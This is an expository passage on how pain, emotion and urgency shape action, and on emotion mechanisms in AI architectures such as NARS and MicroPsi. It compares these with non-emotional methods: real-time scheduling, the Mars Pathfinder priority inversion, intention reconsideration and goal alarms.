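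A hand on a hot stove has a terminal urgency of about a second, the time before the burn becomes serious. People who feel no pain can know that hot stoves are dangerous and still leave a hand on one, because they lack the information that it is being injured. The surgeon Paul Brand tried the obvious remedy, a sensor.

Brand treated people with leprosy, which can destroy the nerves that carry pain, so his patients injured their hands and feet without noticing. His memoir, written with Philip Yancey, describes how his team built gloves and socks with pressure sensors that set off a sound or a light. The patients tended to ignore the warnings. Electric shocks to a part of the body that still had feeling got more attention, but patients who wanted to finish a job would switch the system off first.

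Brand's patients are the best case for giving an agent something more than information. They had an accurate warning and a good reason to heed it, but it did not control what they did. The emotion theorist Nico Frijda called an emotion's tendency to take priority over other thoughts and actions, even against a person's intention, "control precedence". Ordinary pain has it, but Brand's alarm lacked it because his patients could switch the alarm off. A robot's designer could connect the sensor directly to the motors and prevent the planner from switching it off. That would copy the priority of pain without the suffering, but the robot would sometimes abandon a job that was worth a small injury.

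A few people feel pain but don't seem to mind it. In 1988 Marcelo Berthier and colleagues described six patients with this condition, called pain asymbolia, after strokes or other damage near the insula, a region deep in the side of the brain. They could recognize a painful stimulus but did not pull away normally or show the usual distress. So a person can detect an injury without feeling compelled to respond, much as Brand's patients could hear the alarm and carry on.

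### Panic, distress and narrowed attention

An emotion strong enough to override intention can also override good judgment. In *From Threat to Fear* (2009), Mobbs, Marchant and colleagues had 24 people flee through a virtual maze from one of two predators. One caught them in 87.5% of chases and the other in 12.5%. People more often pressed keys that would have sent them into a wall when fleeing the more dangerous predator. Those whose errors increased most also tended to report more panic, with a correlation of 0.35.

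That correlation would account for only about 12% of the variation between people. The reported p-value of 0.048 is consistent with a one-tailed test, which assumes that panic could only increase errors. A two-tailed test would give about 0.09. The experimenters programmed how often each predator would succeed, making it vanish at the last moment in the other chases, so the errors can't explain the difference in capture rates. *Intersect between brain mechanisms of conditioned threat, active avoidance, and reward*, a later review, nevertheless says that the errors led to capture. The study is modest evidence that panic makes movements clumsier, and it fits Simon's idea that an alarm which keeps going off can disrupt the response it started.

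Outside the laboratory, psychologists use questionnaires to measure negative urgency, the tendency to act rashly when distressed, for example by doing something to feel better now and regretting it later. Ayca Coskunpinar and colleagues (2013) combined 96 studies of impulsive traits and alcohol, and found a correlation of about 0.35 between negative urgency and drinking problems, among the strongest for any trait they examined. As with panic in the maze, most of the variation between people remains unexplained. Heavy drinking might also make people more distressed and more impulsive, so the correlation does not show which came first.

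A 2011 review by Cyders and Coskunpinar found that questionnaires about impulsive traits in general correlate at only about 0.1 with laboratory tasks meant to measure impulsive behaviour. The questionnaires clearly measure something different from how fast a person presses a key. Negative urgency also involves no external deadline. Someone who drinks to end an argument in his head is responding promptly, but only his own discomfort makes the matter urgent, and the drink may do nothing about the cause of that discomfort.

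Stress also affects what people notice. According to *Follow the heart or the head?*, strong emotion from a nearby threat can push people to react quickly and interfere with their thinking. Nancy Steblay's 1992 review of eyewitness experiments found that when a weapon was visible, people described the culprit less accurately (an effect size of 0.55) and were slightly worse at picking the culprit out of a line-up (0.13). Fear may not be the only reason, since later experiments found that a harmless but unexpected object can also distract witnesses.

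Narrow attention helps if it is focused on the right thing. Grant Shields and colleagues (2016) combined 51 experiments on acute stress and found that it impaired working memory by about 0.2 standard deviations and the ability to switch between ways of thinking by about 0.3. It also improved the ability to hold back an automatic response by about 0.3, which suggests that stress does not simply make people impulsive. A stressed person may be quite good at stopping a movement but slow to see that the plan itself is wrong, and in the desert that slowness would probably matter more than the improved restraint.

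Giora Keinan (1987) gave 101 students decision problems on a computer and threatened some of them with electric shocks. The threatened students more often chose an answer before they had looked at all the options, and they went through the options in a less orderly way. Emotion cut their deliberation short, as the claim about urgency predicts, even though they had no time limit.

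## AI architectures that include an emotion mechanism

Several researchers have built a mechanism they call emotion into an AI system so that it thinks about the right things when time is short. Most of them work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that could handle any kind of problem. Comparing the same system with and without the mechanism would show whether it helps. Replacing the mechanism with a simple priority rule, such as working on whichever important goal is due soonest, would show whether it has to resemble emotion.

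### How NARS shares out its time

The computer scientist Pei Wang designed NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, to work with limited resources. In *Self in NARS, an AGI System*, Wang, Li and Hammer (2018) define intelligence as the ability to adapt to an environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. For NARS, this means that processing power and memory are fixed, problems can arrive at any moment, including ones nobody foresaw, and solutions may lose value over time. NARS is therefore a bounded agent in a changing world, so if any program needs an equivalent of emotion, NARS should.

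NARS works in short steps. At each step it selects a concept from memory, then a task and a belief linked to that concept, and draws whatever conclusions follow from the two. A task may be a goal, a question or a new piece of information. NARS can leave a task after any number of steps and may never return to it, so it makes progress on a goal only if it keeps selecting that goal.

*The Conceptual Design of OpenNARS 3.1.0* (Wang, Hammer and colleagues, 2020) describes the three numbers that guide the selection, each between 0 and 1. Priority is an item's current claim on processing time. Durability determines how long that claim lasts. After each fixed period, the priority p is multiplied by the durability d. Quality reflects the item's lasting value and sets a minimum for its priority. For example, if a goal has a priority of 0.8 and a durability of 0.5, its priority falls to 0.4 after one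 period, 0.2 after two and 0.1 after three. If the goal's quality is 1 and the minimum is a tenth of the quality, the priority then stays at 0.1.

NARS selects items by lottery, with each item's chance roughly proportional to its priority. Wang and colleagues prefer this to a strict ranking, under which NARS might never select low-priority items, even if it had set their priorities on poor information. When a store is full, NARS drops the item with the lowest priority.

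In NARS, a task's priority is described as its relative urgency, with no absolute deadline. Gradual urgency is treated as the general case and terminal urgency as a special one. But priority also depends on factors such as relevance to the current context, so a high priority doesn't always mean that time is short. NARS is not guaranteed to meet every deadline.

### What satisfaction changes

The emotion mechanism starts from a quantity called satisfaction. Every event has a desire value, which is how strongly NARS treats it as a goal, and a truth value, which reflects the evidence that it is the case. Satisfaction is how close the two values are, from 0 to 1. If we measure closeness as 1 minus the difference, and the event "the battery is full" has a desire value of 0.9 and a truth value of 0.2 for a robot, the robot's satisfaction with that event is 0.3.

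At each step, NARS also updates its overall satisfaction, using the value for the event it has just processed. Wang and colleagues call this overall satisfaction the system's happiness or pleasure. In *NARS as an AGI*, a set of lecture notes, a concept that is usually active when overall satisfaction is high becomes liked, and one that is usually active when it is low becomes disliked.

These values change processing in several ways. Concepts that NARS strongly likes or dislikes get more processing than concepts it is indifferent to. A goal loses priority once it is mostly satisfied. When NARS's overall satisfaction is low, it tends to work on existing goals instead of creating new ones. In highly emotional situations, it acts on less certain beliefs so that it can respond quickly.

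In NARS, the effect of emotion most relevant to urgency is that it lowers the confidence needed to act on a belief. NARS measures confidence as w/(w + 1), where w is the amount of evidence. If it normally requires a confidence of at least 0.8, it needs four units of evidence to act. If strong emotion lowers the threshold to 0.5, it needs only one. Cisek's urgency signal has a similar effect on people, but it grows as time passes, whereas the threshold in NARS depends on the strength of the emotion, which may be unrelated to any deadline.

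NARS also has a tendency that could slow its response to danger. It raises the priority of items associated with high overall satisfaction and lowers the priority of those associated with low satisfaction. Wang and colleagues call this tendency "pleasure-seeking" and make its strength adjustable. Thoughts about a fire would lose priority because they are unpleasant but gain it because the system strongly dislikes fire. The net effect depends on how the designer sets the parameters.

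NARS can also reason about its own satisfaction, because "feel" operations report the value to it as if it were something it had perceived. It can then build more complex categories, such as regret, which combines dissatisfaction with a past event that NARS itself caused. It could also learn one way of responding to "danger" and apply it to dangers with quite different causes.

Besides satisfaction, the 2020 design includes three other overall measures, which Wang and other colleagues had proposed in 2016 but which had not yet been implemented. One of them, busyness, measures how short of time the system is. NARS would update it from the priorities of the items it selects, which takes almost no computation. The ideal value is about 0.5, and both overload and idleness would reduce the system's pleasure. Busyness is close to a measure of time pressure on the whole agent, but it doesn't show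 which goal is running out of time. A designer could also include it without calling it an emotion.

### Forty-two steps to a wolf

Xiang Li, one of Wang's doctoral students, added more specific emotions to NARS in *Functionalist Emotion Model in Artificial General Intelligence* (2021): hope, fear, anxiety, disappointment, relief and sadness. Each one begins with a test of how an event relates to a goal. We can follow an urgent goal through the system using one of Li's examples, which involves a wolf.

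Suppose NARS controls a robot that is cataloguing trees. The system has the goal of not being hurt, with a priority of 0.2, and the belief that if a wolf approaches, the robot will be hurt 42 inference steps later. Then a wolf comes into view.

1. The sighting enters a buffer, a small short-term store for new information. If the buffer is full and the sighting has a lower priority than everything in it, NARS discards the sighting and the robot goes on cataloguing.
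2. Otherwise, NARS immediately anticipates that the robot will be hurt. In the older design a sighting had to wait for selection first, and the predicted event could happen while it waited.
3. NARS compares the anticipation with the goal. Fear arises if it desires something at more than 0.5 but expects it at less than 0.45. The robot desires not to be hurt at 0.95 and expects this at 0.1, so it is afraid.
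4. Fear raises the goal's priority and durability.
5. NARS is now more likely to select the goal and look for an action that serves it. In Li's example it runs away, because somebody has given it a rule that fear creates a desire to run.
6. If the wolf does not hurt the robot after all, relief lowers the goal's priority again.

The new priority in the fourth step combines four numbers:

1 − (1 − P)(1 − E)(1 − C)(1 − T)

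P is the old priority, E is the desire for the goal, C is the gap between what NARS desires and what it expects, and T is how soon the event will happen. Li calls this an "or" function because a high value for any one of the numbers gives a high result. Li's example formula for hope lacks the "1 −" at the start, which must be a slip, since strong hope would then lower the priority. Li also defines T as the time remaining, but it must measure nearness for a closer danger to cause more fear.

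With these corrections, the goal's priority rises from 0.2 to 0.999 if the wolf is near (T = 0.9) and to 0.995 if it is far away (T = 0.1). The deadline hardly matters because the desire not to be hurt is strong enough to raise the priority to 0.96 by itself. Two important goals under threat will therefore end up with nearly the same priority, even if one is due now and the other in an hour. Multiplying desire by nearness would preserve the difference in urgency, giving 0.86 if the wolf is near and 0.10 if it is far away.

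NARS selects concepts at random, weighted by priority, so even a priority of 0.999 does not guarantee that it will select the goal in time. Suppose memory holds 99 other concepts with an average priority of 0.2, and that the robot will run as soon as NARS selects the goal. Without fear, the goal has a 1% chance of being selected at each step and a 34% chance of being selected at least once in the 42 steps before the wolf arrives. Fear raises the 34% to 87%, which still leaves about one case in eight where the wolf arrives before NARS has considered the goal.

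NARS needs an interrupt less than most systems do, since each inference takes only milliseconds and it then selects what to process next. But selecting often doesn't guarantee that it selects the right thing, and fear in NARS only makes the right selection more likely. Simon's interrupt would avoid this problem.

Li intends relief in NARS to release more attention the further the actual outcome is from the feared one, but the printed formula does the opposite. It multiplies the old priority by the gap between the two outcomes, so the wider the gap, the less the priority falls.

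### The aircraft game

Li tested the mechanism in a simple video game written by Boyang Xu. NARS controls an aircraft at the bottom of the screen and has to shoot down enemy planes before they get past. It can move left, move right, stop or fire. Every 250 milliseconds it receives input showing whether enemies are to the left, to the right or straight ahead. For the first 200 steps it acts at random and forms beliefs about which actions lead to success.

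Li then compared NARS with and without emotion over 200 seconds of play, while the game sent information about the enemy planes but never repeated the goal. With emotion, NARS selected the goal at least twice as often and got a better score. Without emotion, the goal usually didn't become active enough for NARS to act on its own, so the plane could stay stuck in one place for a long time. When NARS didn't act, it also had little chance to detect its wrong beliefs.

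Li compares the same agent with and without the mechanism, a test that most designs in this field lack. But Li shows the scores in one figure for each condition and does not give an average, a number of games or any measure of chance variation. Raising the goal's priority makes the agent select it more often, so the score is the only evidence of whether the change helped.

The version of NARS without emotion was a weak baseline because it tended to neglect its only goal. A timer that reminded it of the goal every few seconds might have fixed this. The game could send such reminders, and Li describes this as another way to run the test, but reports no score for comparing reminders with emotion. Giving the goal a fixed high priority would have been another obvious alternative to test. The experiment therefore suggests that NARS needs some way to keep an unfinished goal active, but does not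 show whether that should be an emotion.

The game is also a poor test of urgency. A plane near the bottom of the screen is more urgent than one that has just appeared, but NARS learned only the horizontal direction of each plane, so it could not determine which would escape first. NARS also had only one goal, so it never had to drop one goal for another.

In the experiment, the emotion Li calls disappointment helped NARS correct false rules rather than raise priorities. NARS sometimes learned a false rule during the random phase, such as flying left when the enemy was on the right, because a stray bullet had happened to hit another plane. Following that rule took it to the edge of the screen, where the predicted success did not occur. Each failure counted as evidence against the rule, until a better rule overtook it. This is useful, but many programs learn from failed predictions, and doing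 so has no special connection with acting in time.

Li also found that the mechanism could do harm. When NARS had learned a false rule and its arousal was high, it kept flying the plane to the right despite outside instructions to go left. This is unsurprising, since the priority formula raises any strongly desired goal almost to the maximum. Li dealt with the problem by activating the goal only when its priority fell below a certain level, but was not sure that this was the right solution. Anxiety, relief and sadness played no significant part in the game. Li nevertheless concludes that the work confirmed the necessity of emotion in AI, but one game with one rival is far too little evidence to establish that.

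### Emotion as a setting of the whole system

The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner took a different approach in his PSI theory, which Joscha Bach developed into an AI architecture called MicroPsi. These designs change how the whole agent thinks instead of attaching fear to a particular goal. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) points out that MicroPsi also specifies where an agent's goals come from, which many architectures leave vague. The agent has built-in needs, an unmet need produces an urge, and the agent's goals are situations that would satisfy the need. NARS, by contrast, gets all its original goals from outside.

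The urges affect a few global settings called modulators. Arousal controls how fast the agent processes information and how ready it is to act. The resolution level controls how much detail it considers when it perceives, remembers and plans. The selection threshold controls how hard it is for another goal to replace the current one.

In *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI*, Mikeda and Goertzel (2026) adapt Bach's account of how an agent's needs determine each modulator. Arousal is the sum of the urges. The resolution level is the difference between the overall urge and the urgency. The selection threshold, which they call focus, combines the strength of the leading goal with its urgency.

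Suppose a robot needs energy and also needs to explore, and its selection threshold is the average of the strongest urge and the urgency. The urge to explore is always 0.2. The urge for energy is 0.2 when the battery is full and 0.7 when it is low.

| Situation | Urgency | Arousal | Resolution level | Selection threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery full | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Battery low, charger open all night | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
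| Battery low, charger about to close | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.75 |

A low battery raises arousal whether or not the charger is about to close. If there is plenty of time, the robot also thinks in more detail, which makes sense because the matter is important and delay does little harm. If the charger is about to close, the resolution level drops sharply and the robot takes a route it knows instead of comparing several. The high threshold stops it from exploring on the way, but would also slow its response to a fire unless the new urge was strong enough to overcome it.

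In this tradition, an emotion is largely a name for a pattern of needs and modulators. An observer might call the robot in the last row of the table anxious. Like Keinan's threatened students, it would stop comparing options early.

The design keeps importance and urgency apart, which Li's formula for fear largely fails to do. It also needs little computation, since a few sums adjust everything the agent does. But subtracting urgency from the urge is a crude way to decide how deeply to think, because the ratio of importance to urgency is what mattered in the stopping-time example. If an urge of 0.4 and an urgency of 0.2 both double, the resolution level doubles too, from 0.2 to 0.4, and the robot thinks in more detail even though the ratio is the same.

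Mikeda and Goertzel cite no experiment that compared a MicroPsi agent with the same agent under fixed modulators. A simple test would be to hold each modulator at its average value and see whether the robot still reached the charger. Another version could set the resolution level directly from the minutes remaining, without using urges.

Some other architectures are not ready for this kind of test. LIDA models the mind as a repeated cycle of understanding, attending and acting, with feelings and emotions supplying the motivation. According to *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, this motivational part is in the conceptual model but has not been implemented in the software. CLARION, another model of the mind, has a motivational subsystem that its developers describe as rudimentary.

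### OpenPsi and MetaMo

OpenPsi, developed by Ben Goertzel and his colleagues, also descends from Dörner's theory. It updates the modulators according to how new an event is, how much it helps the agent's goals, how much effort it demands and how risky it is. The modulators change how the agent pursues its goals, but not the goals themselves.

Lian and Goertzel's MetaMo framework, presented in 2025, formalises an agent's motivational state as a pair made up of its goals and its modulators. At each update, the agent interprets the situation and then decides what to do. Two broad aims influence both steps. Individuation favours stability and staying within safe limits, while transcendence favours exploration and change.

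MetaMo also requires the updates to be stable. If x and y are two motivational states, d is the distance between them and F is one complete update, then

d(F(x), F(y)) ≤ c · d(x, y) + ε, with c < 1

This means a small difference between two states cannot grow into a large one over a few updates. If c is 0.8 and ε is 0.01, states that start 0.5 apart will be at most 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.01 = 0.41 apart after one update. An agent with this property should not panic just because it was slightly more nervous than usual when an alarm went off.

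Mikeda and Goertzel combine OpenPsi and MetaMo in a design for conversational agents. Here the agent's needs include competence, reducing uncertainty and caring for the user. In one example, a distressed student starts a guided reflection session. The agent's need to care for the student rises sharply, its arousal and resolution level increase, and its state corresponds to concern. It decides to show empathy and then guide the student's breathing.

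The agent makes this choice by combining a fast evaluation, which attends to the most pressing need, with a slow one, which weighs the possible actions against all its goals. The fast evaluation has weight λ and the slow one has weight 1 − λ, where

λ = σ(α · urgency + β · arousal − γ · need for careful thought)

The function σ turns any number into a weight between 0 and 1, and α, β and γ are constants. If all three constants are 2, the urgency is 0.9, the arousal is 0.8 and the need for careful thought is 0.2, then λ is about 0.95, so the fast evaluation almost completely determines what the agent does.

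But the agent needs both evaluations to calculate a weighted average. It would have to finish the slow one and then largely ignore it, which would save no time. A designer could make the agent skip the slow evaluation whenever λ was high, but that would be the sort of abrupt switch that Mikeda and Goertzel want to avoid. In the design as written, emotion changes how much each evaluation counts, and only a lower resolution level could save time, by making the slow evaluation quicker.

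The design also has trouble representing a deadline, because it calculates each urge from the size of an unmet need without considering the time left to meet it. Mikeda and Goertzel call this calculation an urgency function, and in it a large shortfall produces a disproportionately strong urge. Someone who has to submit a visa form by midnight needs the same help at six in the evening as at ten to twelve, so the agent's urge to help would be equally strong at both times unless another part of the agent took the time into account.

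A further rule, the governor, smooths the motivational state between cycles by mixing the old state with the newly calculated one. If the new calculation gets a weight of 0.2, a value that should jump from 0.2 to 1 takes ten cycles to pass 0.9. Individuation reduces the weight further, and MetaMo also lowers it near safety limits, so the carried-over state would change most slowly when the agent was in danger. The slow change may do only limited harm, because the agent derives its modulators from its current needs before the governor acts.

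Mikeda and Goertzel distinguish feelings, which come before an action, from emotions, which come after it. They say that a feeling such as concern, which summarizes the agent's needs and modulators, prepares the decision. But their formulas for choosing an action do not include feelings, so the agent would choose the same action if its feelings were removed and its modulators kept. An emotion, such as relief that something worked, compares the result with what the agent expected and changes what the agent learns, but it comes too late to speed up the action that caused it.

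Mikeda and Goertzel describe the design as an architectural synthesis, not a complete implemented system, so nobody could yet test the whole of it. The conversation with the distressed student illustrates how the parts should work together. Mikeda and Goertzel report no comparison between this agent and one without the emotion mechanism, or one with a simple rule for urgent requests, and they cite no such comparison for OpenPsi or MetaMo.

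### Agents that learn from reward

Researchers have also added emotion to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring more reward. Thomas Moerland, Joost Broekens and Catholijn Jonker surveyed this work in 2018. In these systems, the agent's emotion may come from its internal needs or from an appraisal of what an event means for its goals. The emotion may then change the reward, how the agent learns or which action it chooses. Many of these uses have little to do with urgency. For example, an agent that explores more when it is bored may learn faster, but that does not make it better at meeting deadlines.

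*Functional Emotion Modeling in Biomimetic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is early-stage work. It notes that scientists still poorly understand how emotional states contribute to planning in animals, and it proposes a set of assumptions about how such learning might work, for example that it is unsupervised and that only a few concepts are active at once.

An older robot experiment is more relevant to acting in time. Sandra Gadanho and John Hallam (2001) built a model of emotion into a learning robot and used it to decide when the robot should interrupt what it was doing and choose again, which is the job Simon had given emotion. They compared the model with more conventional ways of detecting important events and concluded that emotion could be useful for this purpose. The result supports using a model of emotion to detect important events, but it does not show that a robot needs one, since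 any method that made the robot reconsider at the right moments would also work.

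## Handling urgency without emotion

For more than half a century, engineers have built machines that act in time without giving them anything they call emotion. In a real-time system, such as the computer that controls a car's brakes, a correct answer that arrives late counts as a failure. These systems are the hardest test for the claim that a bounded agent needs an equivalent of emotion, and their failures may show what emotion could add.

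### Deadlines in real-time computing

The simplest way for a computer to react to something urgent is a hardware interrupt. An electrical signal makes the processor save its place in the current program, run a short routine that deals with the event, and then return to the program. Simon described a similar mechanism in people. If two signals arrive together, the processor handles the one with the higher priority first, using priorities that the designer has usually set in advance.

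In 1973 Liu and Layland, in *Scheduling Algorithms for Multiprogramming in a Hard-Real-Time Environment*, worked out how much a single processor can do if every task has to meet its deadline. One of their examples is a computer that keeps an antenna pointed at a spacecraft. Task i comes round every Tᵢ units of time, needs Cᵢ units of processing, and must finish before it next comes round. They considered a rule now known as earliest deadline first, which always runs the task whose deadline is nearest, and proved that it meets every deadline if and only if

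C₁/T₁ + C₂/T₂ + … + Cₘ/Tₘ ≤ 1

The tasks together must not need more than 100% of the processor's time. If they do, no other rule can meet all the deadlines either.

Fixed priorities do worse than earliest deadline first. Suppose three tasks recur every 3, 4 and 5 units of time, and the first two need 1 unit each time. The best fixed order gives the highest priority to the most frequent task. In the first 5 units, the first two tasks run twice each, which leaves only 1 unit for the third. Earliest deadline first leaves the third task slightly more than 2. At time 3, for instance, it keeps running the third task, which is due at 5, because the first is not due again until 6. With many tasks, fixed priorities can guarantee every deadline only if the tasks use less than about 70% of the processor.

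Earliest deadline first is a pure response to terminal urgency. It needs one fact about each task, and comparing deadlines takes almost no time. But the guarantee depends on five assumptions:

- Tasks with hard deadlines come round at regular intervals.
- Each task only has to finish before it next comes round.
- The tasks are independent of one another.
- Each task always takes the same time.
- Any irregular task is a special routine, for example for starting up or recovering from a failure, and has no hard deadline.

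The last assumption leaves out most emergencies, which are irregular and do have hard deadlines. Liu and Layland thought the regular intervals and constant running times were the hardest assumptions to defend. Without them, a designer can still plan for the worst case by assuming that each task always arrives at the shortest possible interval and takes the longest possible time. Suppose a robot may have to respond to a fire at any moment, and the response takes 2 seconds of processing and must finish within 10. The designer would have to reserve a fifth of the processor's time for fires, even if the robot met only one a year.

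### More work than time

The theorem also doesn't cover which deadline to miss when the processor can't meet them all. Suppose job A needs 4 units of work by time 5 and is worth 1, while job B needs 4 units by time 6 and is worth 100. Only 6 of the 8 units can be done by time 6. Earliest deadline first runs A until time 4, so B is half finished when its deadline passes, and the total value is 1. A scheduler that took value into account would drop A and finish B at time 4, for a total of 100.

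Importance alone is also a poor guide. If A needed only 1 unit by time 2, there would be time for both jobs, but a scheduler that always ran the most valuable job first would finish B at time 4 and lose A unnecessarily. A better rule is to run jobs in order of deadline if they all fit, and otherwise to drop those worth least for the time they take. This is only a rule of thumb, because finding the best set of jobs to drop is NP-hard in general.

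Some jobs can also stop early with a usable result, as anytime algorithms do. If 2 units of work on the original job A gave a rough answer worth 0.8, the scheduler could stop A at time 2 and finish B at time 6, for a total value of 100.8.

A scheduler of this kind has some of emotion's control precedence, since an urgent job takes over the processor whatever the current program was doing. But it doesn't appraise anything. Somebody has to set A's value at 1 and B's at 100, and the scheduler will keep using those numbers after the situation has changed.

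### The resets on Mars

Sensible priorities can still fail if tasks depend on one another. Mars Pathfinder landed on 4 July 1997, and its computer began to reset itself within days, according to *What really happened on Mars Rover Pathfinder* (Jones, 1997). *What really happened on Mars?* (Reeves, 1997), by the leader of the spacecraft's software team, explains the cause.

Eight times a second, one high-priority task distributed data from the instruments, and another, with an even higher priority, set up the next round. A weather task had a much lower priority. The weather task and the distribution task sometimes needed the same software lock, which only one task could hold at a time. The failure then went like this:

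1. The weather task took the lock.
2. Several tasks of medium priority interrupted it before it could release the lock.
3. The distribution task needed the lock, so it had to wait for the weather task, which was itself waiting for the medium-priority tasks.
4. The set-up task found that the distribution task had not finished, treated this as an error and started a reset.

Engineers call this priority inversion, because an urgent task waits for less urgent ones. The remedy is priority inheritance, in which a task holding a lock takes on the priority of the most urgent task waiting for it. In effect, a goal's urgency passes to whatever the goal depends on, just as someone who has to leave a burning building should treat finding the door key as urgent.

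The operating system's supplier had left this option off by default for speed, and Reeves's team missed it. They had seen the problem before the landing but could not reproduce it, and they gave priority to the landing software. Data arrived faster on Mars than in any of their tests, which made the problem worse. Once they knew about the resets, they reproduced the failure in the laboratory in less than 18 hours, then sent a correction to the spacecraft.

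The reset matters as much to the argument about emotion as the fault that caused it. The set-up task checked only whether the distribution task had finished, so it could catch a delay even if nobody had foreseen the cause. The response was crude, because it postponed the rest of that day's activities until the next day. Jones wrote that each reset also lost data, but Reeves says that data already collected survived.

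### When to reconsider a plan

Pathfinder's programmers decided in advance what its tasks were. An agent that makes its own plans must also decide whether a new event is a good reason to reconsider them. Cariani's *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* describes an influential answer from a 1988 paper by Michael Bratman, David Israel and Martha Pollack. Their agent has beliefs, desires and intentions, and its intentions form plans. By default, it filters out any option that conflicts with its current plans, which saves it from deliberating about everything it could do. A second mechanism, the filter override, lets some conflicting options through.

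In Cariani's example, someone has booked a trip to New York to see a musical when a favourite artist announces a concert in Washington on the same dates. The filter would normally discard the concert as an option. If the override lets it through, the person compares the two and may still choose the musical. Like Beaudoin and Sloman's attention filter, the override has to be quicker than deliberation and will sometimes be wrong. Bratman and his colleagues did not say how the override should work.

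In *Introducing the Tileworld*, Pollack and Ringuette (1990) describe a simulated grid for testing such rules. An agent earns points by filling holes with tiles, and holes appear and disappear while it thinks or moves. In their version of the override, the agent reconsiders if a new hole is worth more than the current one by a set margin. If the margin is 3 points and the agent is on its way to a 5-point hole, it ignores a new 7-point hole but stops to think about a 9-point one.

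In 1991 David Kinny and Michael Georgeff used a simpler Tileworld to compare agents that reconsidered their intentions at fixed intervals. A "cautious" agent reconsidered at every tick, a "bold" one only after completing its current intention, and others fell in between. According to Cariani, bold agents did best when the world changed slowly, and cautious agents when it changed very fast.

A simple model shows why the best interval might depend on the rate of change. Suppose each reconsideration costs r, important changes arrive at a rate of λ per tick, and each one costs h per tick until the agent notices it. If the agent reconsiders every k ticks, a change goes unnoticed for k/2 ticks on average, so the total cost per tick is

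r/k + λhk/2

Suppose an agent reconsiders its plan every k ticks. Each reconsideration loses r units of value, changes arrive at an average rate of λ per tick, and each change loses h units for every tick it goes unnoticed. The average loss per tick is then r/k + λhk/2, which is lowest when k = √(2r/(λh)). If r is 2, h is 1 and a change comes every hundred ticks, the agent should reconsider every 20 ticks. If changes come four times as often, it should reconsider every 10. An agent could set this interval from a running count of recent surprises, without anything like anxiety.

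In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated the experiment on a larger scale. In her Tileworld, the agent also had to manage its fuel and could earn extra points for matching tiles to holes. She tested 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials of 80,000 ticks for each combination, or 7,854 trials in all. The most committed agent seldom reconsidered before finishing its plan, while the least committed one stopped to weigh every change it noticed.

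Agents with stronger commitments tended to do better, and the most committed agent outscored the least committed one on average at every rate of change. The t-statistic for this difference, which compares its size with the uncertainty in the measurements, was 1.1 in the slowest world, 7.0 at a rate of 20 and 0.7 in the fastest world, at a rate of 60, so the differences at the two extremes could be due to chance. In the slowest worlds there was usually time to think about everything. Faster change increased the harm from unnecessary thinking, but also the harm from missed opportunities, and in the fastest world neither agent completed more than a few tasks.

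Pollack's result seems to conflict with the success of cautious agents in Kinny and Georgeff's fast worlds. This may be partly because her agents filtered options by content, while Kinny and Georgeff's reconsidered at fixed intervals. In a fast world, an agent that ignores every new option until its plan is complete stands to lose more than one that makes exceptions for valuable options.

Cariani prefers an override that responds to what has changed. He thinks the points rule is too closely tied to Tileworld, since it should not matter to an agent that needs only one more point to reach its target that another hole is worth nine. Comparing the overall desirability of the options would be more general, but deliberation already does roughly that, so the override would save little computation. He proposes that an agent should reconsider when an option beats its current intention by a set margin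 on at least one factor that it can assess with almost no computation. In Tileworld, the factors might be a hole's value and its distance. A designer could add the time left before an option expires. The agent would then sometimes stop to consider an unwanted pen whose discount was about to end, without being committed to buying it.

Cariani has not yet tested the proposal in simulations. It also has a weakness in emergencies, because the override compares an option only with an existing intention that answers the same question. If the agent has no such intention, the option has to wait for ordinary deliberation. A robot cataloguing trees may have no intention about where to shelter, so a good shelter could not trigger the override when a storm came. A broader question, such as what to do next, would fix this case, but the designer would have to choose the questions well.

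These planners reproduce two features of emotion. Commitment protects a plan from distraction, much like the lock in Oatley and Johnson-Laird's theory, and the override acts as an interrupt. Neither requires the agent to be in a special state or makes it plan faster after the interruption.

### Alarms that allow for the work

An agent also has to start in time on goals it has known about for weeks. In 1995 Norman and Long, in *Alarms*, proposed attaching an alarm to each goal. An alarm is an intensity that changes over time, and the agent considers the goal when the intensity reaches a threshold. The intensity peaks at

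latest starting time = deadline − time required

Suppose a warehouse robot needs an hour to prepare an order of frozen food due at five o'clock. It should not start before noon, because the food would thaw, and it must start by four to finish on time. The alarm's intensity therefore rises steadily from 0 at noon to its maximum at four. If the maximum is 8 and the threshold is 4, the robot considers the order at two. The threshold rises when the robot is busy. At a threshold of 6 it would wait until three, and above 8 it would not consider the order at all. If the robot has already committed an hour to other jobs, it evaluates the alarm as if it were an hour later, so at a threshold of 4 it would consider the order at one.

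For the dam that will fail in ten years, the alarm would peak after six months, when the engineers have to start. The mechanism should work better than fear for deadlines of this kind. But it depends on a good estimate of how long the work will take, and an agent that underestimates this will still start too late.

A goal's importance determines the peak of its alarm. Norman and Long adapt a well-known problem in which the hero, Dudley, has to save Nell, who is tied to a railway track. It is also lunchtime, so the alarms for saving Nell and for eating are both near their peaks. Dudley attends to Nell because the alarm for saving her has a much higher peak.

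An alarm's intensity can also jump when small monitoring programs called demons detect one of three dangers: a plan has failed, an action the agent intends would irreversibly prevent it from reaching the goal in time, or an assumption behind the alarm no longer holds. In Norman and Long's simulated warehouse, a customer arrives early at time 20. The alarm for the order jumps above the threshold, and the agent starts on the order. Its threshold rises while it is busy, so the alarm for restocking a shelf peaks at about time 35 without getting its attention. The threshold falls after the agent finishes the order at time 38, and the agent considers the shelf at time 50.

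This single illustrative run, with two goals, shows that the mechanism can behave sensibly, but a comparison with a plain list of latest starting times would be a better test of whether the thresholds help. *Motivation-based direction of planning attention in agents with goal autonomy* (Norman, 1997) developed the alarms further to limit how many goals an agent plans for at once. Beyond some number of goals, keeping track of them would take up most of the agent's effort. The imaginary nursemaid who kept dropping one rescue to start another had this sort of problem.

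Alarms reproduce more of what emotion is supposed to do than any other design without emotion. They combine pressure to act that grows with time, a sudden response to danger and a threshold that protects current work from interruption. Unlike physical arousal, they also account for how long a job takes.

### Attention for general-purpose systems

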